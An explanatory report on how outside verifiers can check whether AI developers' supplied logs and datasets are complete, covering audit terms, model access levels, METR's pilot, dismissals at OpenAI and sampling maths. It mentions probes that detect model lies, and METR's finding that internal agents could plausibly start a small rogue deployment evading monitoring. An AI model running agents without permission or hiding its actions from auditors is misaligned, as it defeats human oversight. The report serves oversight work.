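Facebook and a group of academics founded Social Science One in 2018 to let outside researchers study how the platform affected elections and democracy. In 2020, Facebook gave researchers a dataset on about 38 million web addresses, with counts of how often people had viewed, clicked and shared each one. Researchers understood the US figures to cover all of Facebook's US users, but Facebook had left out those with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of the total. Craig Timberg reported the omission in The Washington Post in September 2021.

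Facebook inferred people's leanings from the political pages they followed, so the half of users missing from the dataset probably took less interest in politics. Suppose the included and excluded users viewed the same number of links, and political links made up 10% of the included users' views and 2% of the excluded users' views. The true share would be 6%, but a researcher using the dataset would find 10%. Academics had already published work based on the data.

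Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. The figures in the two didn't match. Facebook had added random noise to the dataset's counts to protect users' privacy, so one odd figure would have meant little. But the noise mostly cancels out over many web addresses, so it could not easily explain a large shortfall in the totals.

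Facebook apologized to the researchers, blamed a technical error and promised corrected data. Nobody has shown that Facebook left out the users deliberately. An error is plausible because a routine step that drops rows with a blank field could have removed everyone without a political score. The researchers could have found the problem at the start by asking how many US users the figures covered and comparing the answer with the user numbers Facebook gives investors.

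Meta, Facebook's parent company, has also been accused of deliberately removing scam ads from what regulators could see. Its Ad Library lets anyone search for advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation into how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched the library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators then saw few scams, and Meta avoided a crackdown without having to check all its advertisers. Meta told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library also removes them from its platforms.

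Even if that is true, Meta had cleaned up the part of the platform the regulators were checking, so they could no longer use their searches to judge how common scams were elsewhere on it. The regulators could have tested for this by searching for some new terms and comparing the results with those for their usual ones.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard for audits of automated decisions, in which the company must answer a large set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will use. They show that in an audit of 400 questions, split evenly between two groups of people, a company that knows which questions the auditor will use can hide one percentage point of unequal treatment by changing only two answers.

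### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They do this before they know the results, and the FDA later reviews the data itself. Doctors mostly learn about trials from journals, where publication depends on companies, authors and editors. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal publications for 12 antidepressants.

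The FDA listed 74 trials, with 12,564 patients. It judged 38 positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo, and 36 negative or questionable. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36. The articles presented 11 of those 14 as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement.

| Evidence | Positive trials | All trials | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
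| The FDA's full list | 38 | 74 | 51% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 37 | 51 | 73% |
| Published trials, as the articles presented them | 48 | 51 | 94% |

Selective publication raised the share of positive trials from 51% to 73%, and favourable reporting raised it further to 94%. A verifier who checked all 51 published trials against the FDA's reviews would have found the 11 misleading articles, but would still have believed that 73% of trials were positive. To find the 23 unpublished trials, the verifier would have had to start from the FDA's list and check which trials had been published.

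The FDA's list also makes it possible to calculate how much more likely positive trials were to be published than other trials, a ratio that a verifier usually can't know. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials (97%) and 14 of the 36 others (39%), so positive trials were 2.5 times as likely to appear. Among published trials, the odds of a trial not being positive were 14 to 37. Multiplying those odds by this ratio gives the true odds on the FDA's list, 36 to 38.

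The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, which allowed them to compare trials that used different scales. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but selective publication had misled doctors and patients about the size of the benefit when they weighed it against side effects and other treatments.

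Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the bias in the published record came from companies and authors not submitting results, and how much from journals rejecting them. The study therefore proves that the record was biased, but not that any company concealed a trial. By the time it appeared, leading journals required trials to be on a public register before enrolling patients, and a 2007 law had extended US requirements to register trials and post their results.

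Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials without a positive result, 7 had been published as not positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study. Trial registration may have helped, but the other eight were either unpublished or presented as positive.

The FDA had held the list for years before anyone made this comparison in full. An AI verifier would find such a comparison harder to make, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to register safety tests before running them.

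## Agreeing scope, access and payment before the data arrive

Agreeing written terms before the developer supplies any records makes a bad result harder to leave out, just as registering a drug trial in advance does. Without those terms, a developer that finds a damaging log halfway through the audit can argue that the log was never in scope.

### The terms and what each one changes

If the developer writes the questions, it can steer a verifier away from problems without refusing any request. A verifier asked "Did the agents read customer data?" might search only one database, but it would have to search every system to answer "Which systems did the agents reach?" The developer can also steer the verifier by choosing the dates, so the verifier needs the right to extend the agreed period if it finds related activity near the start or end.

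Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from examining a single product. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, and an internal tool may have wider permissions than the public one. An audit could correctly find the public version well controlled, and readers might then wrongly assume the same of the developer's other systems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge.

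Having the verifier draw the sample is safest. The developer first supplies a numbered list of every record in scope. The verifier then picks numbers at random, and the developer hands over those records. The developer must fix the list before it learns the numbers, or it could remove a record that was picked. If 1% of the listed transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whereas a developer that picks the 300 itself can leave out every harmful one.

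A verifier that can search the developer's systems directly can try several search terms and compare the counts. A verifier that has to send requests through the developer's staff depends on how they interpret each request, and also reveals to them what it is looking for. Meta's response to the Japanese regulators' searches is an example of how a company can use that knowledge. A verifier without direct access can at least ask for the exact search command and the number of results with every reply.

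Interviews can uncover a selection rule that nobody wrote down. The engineer who exported a set of logs may remember skipping cases that were still open. But if the developer chooses the interviewees, their accounts are also a selected sample. An investigator who met only the paralegal at Cruise might have learned nothing about the dragging. A verifier therefore needs to choose whom it interviews and to speak to them without a manager present.

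The right to publish was still in dispute in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

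A right of approval lets a developer block an unfavourable report entirely. A right to redact is narrower, but its scope depends on what the contract treats as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract counted every non-public fact as confidential, the developer could remove the evidence for a finding and leave only the conclusion.

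The verifier also needs the right to report what the developer refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and they want a fair process for settling disagreements. Readers can draw such inferences only if they know about the refusal, so a contract that keeps refusals confidential removes the pressure that Milgrom described on developers to disclose.

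If a developer can withdraw from an audit without public notice, it can start several and let only a favourable one finish. If the developer and verifier publish a short notice at the start, naming the verifier and the audit's subject, outsiders will notice when no report follows.

### Queries, model internals and documents

People usually describe access to a model by how much of its internals a verifier can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

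With black-box access, the verifier can send queries and see the answers, but gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words, and may let the verifier train the model further on its own data. With white-box access, the verifier can examine everything, including the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the activations (the values the model computes while answering). Each step up also gives the verifier more documentation on how the developer built and tested the model.

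These labels are not standard. RUSI's paper classes a model's word probabilities and its raw written reasoning as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues include both in an audit that relies on black-box access. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "sufficient access" without defining it, and Hurel and colleagues don't try to define it. A contract is therefore clearer if it lists each item the verifier will get.

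A verifier who queries a model gets outputs that the developer did not select, but they show only how one version of the model behaves now, in the set-up that the developer provided. Documents and logs can show what happened earlier, such as whether one of the model's agents broke into a server last March. Even complete access to the model's weights would not show that. Code can reveal how the developer selected its logs, because the export script contains the filter.

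### When data or computing power can replace access

Developers resist giving access to model internals to protect trade secrets and privacy, so a verifier might accept more queries or computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when such an exchange works. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many adjustable parameters it contained, their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well.

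In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier, which sorts cases into two classes, treated two groups of people. This gap is the absolute difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups, |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|, where f is the classifier and a is the group label. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

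The manipulation task simulated a dishonest developer who received a query but returned the model's response to a different query, chosen to reverse the prediction while leaving the model about as confident. The researchers used 1,500 more small classifiers to train and test the probe to detect this switch. In the lie task, the probe classified replies from four openly available language models as lies or not. The researchers trained it on conversations in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive.

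The table shows how much each resource helped, measured by the average error in the estimated gap for fairness and by AUROC for manipulation and lies. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
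| Fairness | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | Added 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, and 0.01 or less with each further layer | Added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

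Data and computing power mattered most for measuring fairness. Looking at the model's internals adds little, because the gap between groups depends only on the model's answers. If a classifier approves half of each group and the queries are split evenly between two groups, a direct estimate of the gap has a standard error of 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100.

Neither data nor computing power could make up for a complete lack of access when the task was to detect manipulation. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many it had, because the developer had chosen plausible ones. Access to internal layers helped because a whole chain of calculations is harder to fake than a single answer.

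In the lie task, more data could partly replace access to internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. The amount of access that extra data could replace varied between models. For one made by the French company Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers, so suitable terms may differ between developers' models.

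The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie more access lowered the score. A verifier with excellent access could still miss a form of deception it hadn't prepared for.

Goyal and colleagues drew their queries and transcripts at random, so their results don't support giving up access to systems in return for more records that the developer selected from them. They suggest testing logs and internal documents as further resources.

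### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link the access an auditor gets to how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Undisclosed systems or training runs, and any deliberate concealment |
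| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Problems in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and the authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
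| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal that it published only the favourable results. But they still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 adds enough compute accounting to expose major undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, auditors look for deliberate selective disclosure, including fairly small hidden runs.

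In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property and auditors standardized their methods. They were uncertain about AAL-3 and AAL-4, but thought both might follow in 2027.

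Naming a level in the contract makes it harder for a developer to present a three-week test of one model as an assessment of the whole company. But if promised logs never arrive, an audit planned at AAL-2 may support only AAL-1 conclusions, so the contract should tie the final level to what the auditor received.

### METR's pilot as a model contract

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot whose terms are unusually well documented. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was advancing. METR combined this information with its own tests and with published sources.

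METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor changes in response. METR's earlier terms were stricter. Its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, took place under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings with anyone outside the companies.

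In the 2026 pilot, the companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It did not mention some redactions of interesting supporting details. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

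Until it approved the release of its information, any company could also withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part. A company could therefore have left because the assessment was going badly. Suppose six companies join such a pilot and two have poor controls. If each of those two has a 50% chance of leaving and the other four always stay, the report will cover five companies on average, one of them with poor controls. Readers would see a rate of one in five, when the true rate is one in three.

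METR let companies leave the pilot without a public announcement, partly to protect its working relationships. Some companies might have refused to join without that option. METR does not claim that the pilot provided robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards. A later contract could still let companies leave but require METR to announce their departure.

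### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of each kind of access. They rated access that allows changes to a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safety controls or plant hidden behaviour. Read-only access to the weights carries a high risk of theft. Queries are among the safest, though someone who collects enough answers could use them to train a copy of the model.

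In one of the paper's examples, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and someone then published the full model on a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples don't involve evaluators, and the paper describes its ratings as indicative. It therefore gives a good account of what could go wrong, but not of how often verifiers cause a leak.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because a verifier may need the information that a developer most wants to protect. Details of a training method, for example, could explain why a model hides its actions, but they could also help a competitor. Reuters reports that the companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could take such information to rivals. One proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same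 time. Observation could make interviews less candid, and a ban on working at two companies at once would leave fewer people able to compare the companies' practices.

Hurel and colleagues want developers to match the protections to the risk instead of refusing access altogether. Their proposals include credentials that expire automatically, isolated environments that block data exports, and contracts that require verifiers to destroy data afterwards. Verifiers can also limit leaks themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that METR restricts even among its own staff.

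Some of these protections can weaken an audit. RUSI's paper recommends that developers and evaluators log and review evaluators' sessions, and that developers check the evaluators' query patterns. This monitoring may expose an attempt to copy a model, but it also shows the developer what the verifier is testing. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments where the developer can't observe or influence the tests. A neutral party could hold the session logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak. A verifier that must destroy the data can't compare the records with anything it finds later. It could ask to keep the counts and record numbers, which reveal few secrets.

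Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system from the nonprofit OpenMined that uses protected areas of Nvidia chips to run a test without showing the evaluator the developer's model or the developer the evaluator's test. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials had so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

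### Who pays the verifier

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

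Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many audit readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

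The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so it can't show what changing payment alone would have done. An engineer could also return to a chimney and measure it again, an advantage that AI audits often lack because nobody can repeat a check of logs that a developer has since deleted. Still, the trial gives a strong reason to worry about the arrangements in Illinois and the White House accord, under which developers hire their own auditors. A regulator could apply the trial's lessons by collecting fees from developers, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of their work.

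Companies that issue bonds also pay for their own credit ratings, which assess how likely they are to repay. Before 2008, rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tested the effect of payment more directly. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, and in those years Moody's rated the same bonds higher. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

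Others argue that agencies resist the pressure because they need investors to trust their ratings. Covitz and Harrison (2003) looked for signs that agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more. Their study predates the worst ratings of mortgage securities. Investors who pay for ratings can also be biased, since a downgrade reduces the value of bonds they already hold.

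Reputation probably protects the quality of AI audits less well than that of bond ratings. When a bond defaults, everyone can see that its rating was too high, but a poor audit of a rare catastrophic risk may never be exposed. A rating agency can also lose one of its thousands of corporate clients without much harm, whereas an auditor of frontier AI has only a handful of potential clients.

METR relies on donations and has not accepted payment or other funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months.

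Critics still question METR's independence. El Destape notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticized METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Shared backgrounds don't prove bias, and few people without industry experience could do the work. A stronger reason for concern is that METR, by its own account, softened its terms in the pilot because it needed the companies to keep giving it access, even though it took no fee.

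Donations may also not be enough to support many auditors. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that evaluators need a viable business model. Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay for audits at the lower assurance levels, with safeguards such as waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

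### The OpenAI dismissals

Interviews and informal questions work only if employees feel able to answer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of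 speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in a public letter. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluation group. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*,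 described the allegation as sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to answer a verifier's question in good faith.

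The dismissals could affect later audits whichever account is correct. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If employees with bad news become the most cautious, a verifier's interviews will have selection bias even when the verifier chooses the interviewees.

In September 2026, evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions that included protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers signed it. A contract could extend this protection to the developer's staff. It could list the employees who may speak to the verifier and the subjects they may discuss without asking permission. It could also require the developer to put any complaint about those conversations in writing and send the verifier a copy.

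## Testing whether a supplied dataset is complete and accurate

A verifier must check whether the supplied records are accurate and whether any are missing. Financial auditors face the same problem, because they check a company's accounts using records that the company prepared. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires in *AS 1105* that an auditor who uses information produced by the company test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them.

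Many other countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the standard on audit evidence, states that testing a list of payments for proper authorization gives less reliable results if the list is incomplete. On 5 August, IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standard, proposed revising it to strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15 December.

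### Occurrence, completeness, accuracy and cut-off

A company that presents accounts implicitly makes several claims about them. Auditors call these claims assertions and test them separately. The accountancy body ACCA lists the assertions set out in the current international standards, and four of them apply readily to a developer's list of incidents.

| Assertion | What it means for a list of incidents | Example of a failure |
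|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Every listed incident took place and involved the developer's systems | The list includes a security drill |
| Completeness | Every incident that belongs on the list is there | The list leaves out cases still under investigation |
| Accuracy | The details of each incident are right | An entry gives 3 affected servers instead of 30 |
| Cut-off | Each incident appears in the right period | An incident of 30 September appears under October |

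Developers have little reason to invent incidents, but occurrence (whether each record reflects a separate, real event) still matters when a verifier calculates a rate. If 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, a developer could cut the harmful share from 2% to 1% by adding 100,000 copies of harmless transcripts.

Cut-off errors cluster around the start and end of a period. Auditors can look for them in a company's sales by testing transactions from shortly before and after the year-end (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). A verifier checking July to September could ask for the incident records from the last two weeks of June and the first two of October, then look for incidents that the developer dated by when staff closed the case instead of when the agent acted. The parties also need to agree in advance which quarter includes agent runs that began in September and caused harm in October.

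### Why the direction of a test matters

Auditors vouch for a supplied dataset by checking its records against source evidence. This can expose an invented incident or a wrong date, but it cannot reveal a missing record. To find omissions, auditors use tracing, in which they take entries from an independent index and search for them in the dataset. If a record was omitted, the search fails.

Auditors use the same logic to find sales that a company left out of its books. According to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, they can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. They need a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents for goods the company sent but never recorded as sold. To find unrecorded debts, they can look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. For AI incidents, a verifier might use firewall alerts, support tickets or complaints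 from companies whose systems an agent entered.

A developer might log 40 cases of unauthorized access but supply only 12 to an auditor. If a firewall also recorded all 40, the auditor could trace its records to the supplied dataset and find that 70% of the cases were missing.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends tracing records in both directions. In GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), auditors trace from source documents to the database to find missing records, and from the database back to the documents to find wrong or ineligible entries. GAO also reported on completeness and accuracy separately when it reviewed spending data that federal agencies had submitted. It found that accuracy had improved, but that the data for one quarter of 2018 left out awards from 39 financial assistance programs.

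### Rerunning the selection rule and reconciling totals

Before drawing a sample, the verifier asks the developer to explain in writing how it selected the data. The developer should state which systems it searched, the exact query, the dates and time zone, what it removed afterwards and why, and how many records remained after each stage. Under the PCAOB's rules, answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves, so the verifier also reruns the search, which auditors call reperformance.

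Suppose the written query returns 4,212 transcripts, but the supplied dataset contains 4,180. Someone may have removed 32 duplicates by hand, or the developer may have used a slightly different query. The verifier asks for the 32 missing transcripts and reads them. Even if the numbers match, the query itself may exclude relevant transcripts. The verifier can test this by loosening the query, such as by dropping an exclusion or adding a search term, and reading a random sample of the extra transcripts it returns.

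Sometimes an AI developer passes on data from outside, such as a cloud provider's usage figures. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, US financial auditors must learn how a company received and processed such data, and then either test whether the company modified the data or test its controls over them (PCAOB, 2025). Someone verifying an AI developer's data can avoid much of this work by getting the figures directly from the cloud provider.

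The next step is to reconcile the dataset with totals from another system. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list incident records, internal test outputs, logs and monitoring systems among the sources a developer's own auditors might use. An outside verifier could compare the counts in several of these. For example, the program that launches agents might record 50,000 runs, of which the developer says 800 were trials and 240 failed at launch. That leaves 48,960 runs. If the dataset contains only 48,900, 60 runs are unexplained. These are only 0.12% of the total, but they could include every serious incident.

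Two datasets can have the same number of runs but different contents, since 60 duplicates could offset 60 missing runs. In the web-monitoring data that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, a check that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose contents had changed between two readings, because their lengths hadn't changed. A verifier should therefore count the records, compare their identifiers and, where possible, compare their contents.

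Some omissions leave traces in the dataset. GAO suggests looking for missing values, invalid or duplicate identifiers, and dates that are outside the period or in an impossible order. If a system numbers its runs in sequence, a jump from 7,214 to 7,219 means four runs are missing. The developer may have a good explanation, such as cancelled launches, which the verifier can check against the launch program's log. But there will be no gaps to find if the system assigns random identifiers, as many do, or if the developer numbers the records after selecting them.

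A gap in a log's timestamps is stronger evidence of missing records when events are usually frequent. If events occur independently at an average of 20 an hour, the chance that a given hour has none is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so an empty hour probably means that logging stopped or someone removed records. At an average of 2 an hour, the chance is e⁻², or about 14%, so an empty hour is weak evidence. Agents often act in bursts, so the verifier also needs to compare the gap with the system's usual pattern. Gaps are easier to interpret if the system writes a routine "still running" message every minute, because a complete day then has 1,440 of them.

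### Drawing a sample from an independent index

A good index comes from a source that the developer's selection could not affect. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. But IAASA cautions that an independent source doesn't always know enough. A cloud provider can count the chips a developer rented without knowing what ran on them. Records made for another purpose are often useful, as when METR traced messages that OpenAI's agents had posted to one another.

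IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), which covers sampling, requires auditors to gather evidence that the list they sample from is complete. When tracing, the verifier samples from the index, so they have to check its totals and look for gaps, just as they do for the supplied dataset.

The verifier then draws items with a random number generator. Taking every 50th item from a random starting point also works, unless the list has a repeating pattern. If a developer launches agents in batches of 50 and always gives the last one the same task, the verifier could end up with a sample of 200 runs of that task. A block of consecutive records, such as a single week's, seldom represents the whole list. The verifier can also pick suspicious items by hand, but under the US and international standards, it can't project those results to the items it didn't pick.

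The developer has to deliver its whole dataset before the verifier draws the sample. Suppose an index lists 10,000 events and 1,000 of them are missing from the records the developer plans to supply. A random sample of 59 events would include about six of the missing ones. If the developer sees the sample before handing over its dataset, it can add those six records, and the verifier will find all 59. To prevent this, the verifier keeps a copy of the dataset, or a cryptographic commitment that would reveal later changes, before drawing the sample. The index has to stay fixed too.

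For each sampled event, the verifier looks for a record with the same identifier. If the two lists have no identifier in common, it looks for a record with a matching time, system and action. The verifier should decide beforehand how close a match has to be. If it accepts any record within an hour of the event, a busy log will nearly always contain one, and the test will pass even if the right record is missing.

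### How many items to trace

Suppose a share p of the events in the index have no matching record in the dataset. The chance that a random sample of n events contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a defect rate of p or more, the verifier wants this chance to be no greater than α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives the sample size needed when no defect turns up:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

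For a defect rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the verifier needs 59 events. For 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the verifier needs 299. The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by p. If 1% or more of the events were missing from the dataset, all 299 sampled events would appear in it at most 5% of the time.

The size of the index hardly affects how many events a verifier needs to sample. To rule out 1% of events being missing, it needs to sample 258 from an index of 1,000 and 299 from an index of a million. Having millions of logs is therefore not a valid reason for a developer to object that 299 events are too few, provided that the sample is random and the verifier is testing the overall rate of missing events.

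Failures weaken the conclusion quickly. If the verifier finds k defects, the highest rate it can't rule out is the p at which the chance of finding k or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

| Defects found | Upper limit from 59 events | Upper limit from 299 events | Events needed to rule out 5% | Events needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 59 | 299 |
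| 1 | 7.8% | 1.6% | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 2.1% | 124 | 628 |

A verifier should set the sample size and the number of defects it will accept before it starts, or use a plan designed for two stages. Extending the sample after finding a defect gives the developer a second chance to pass. Suppose a verifier finds one defect in 59 events, traces 34 more, and claims to have ruled out a 5% rate of missing events if those all match. A developer with exactly 5% of events missing would pass on the first 59 events 4.8% of the time and on the extended sample another 2.6% of the time, or about 7.5% in total.

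Developers may also say that they can't produce a record because the log is corrupt or its retention period has expired. The verifier shouldn't just replace that record with another. IAASA requires auditors to count an item as a failure if they can't test it by any suitable method. If a verifier finds 57 of 59 events and the developer has lost the logs for the other two, the upper limit on the failure rate is 10.3%, not 5%. The PCAOB also wants auditors to consider why they couldn't examine an item and what the reason might imply about the honesty of management or staff.

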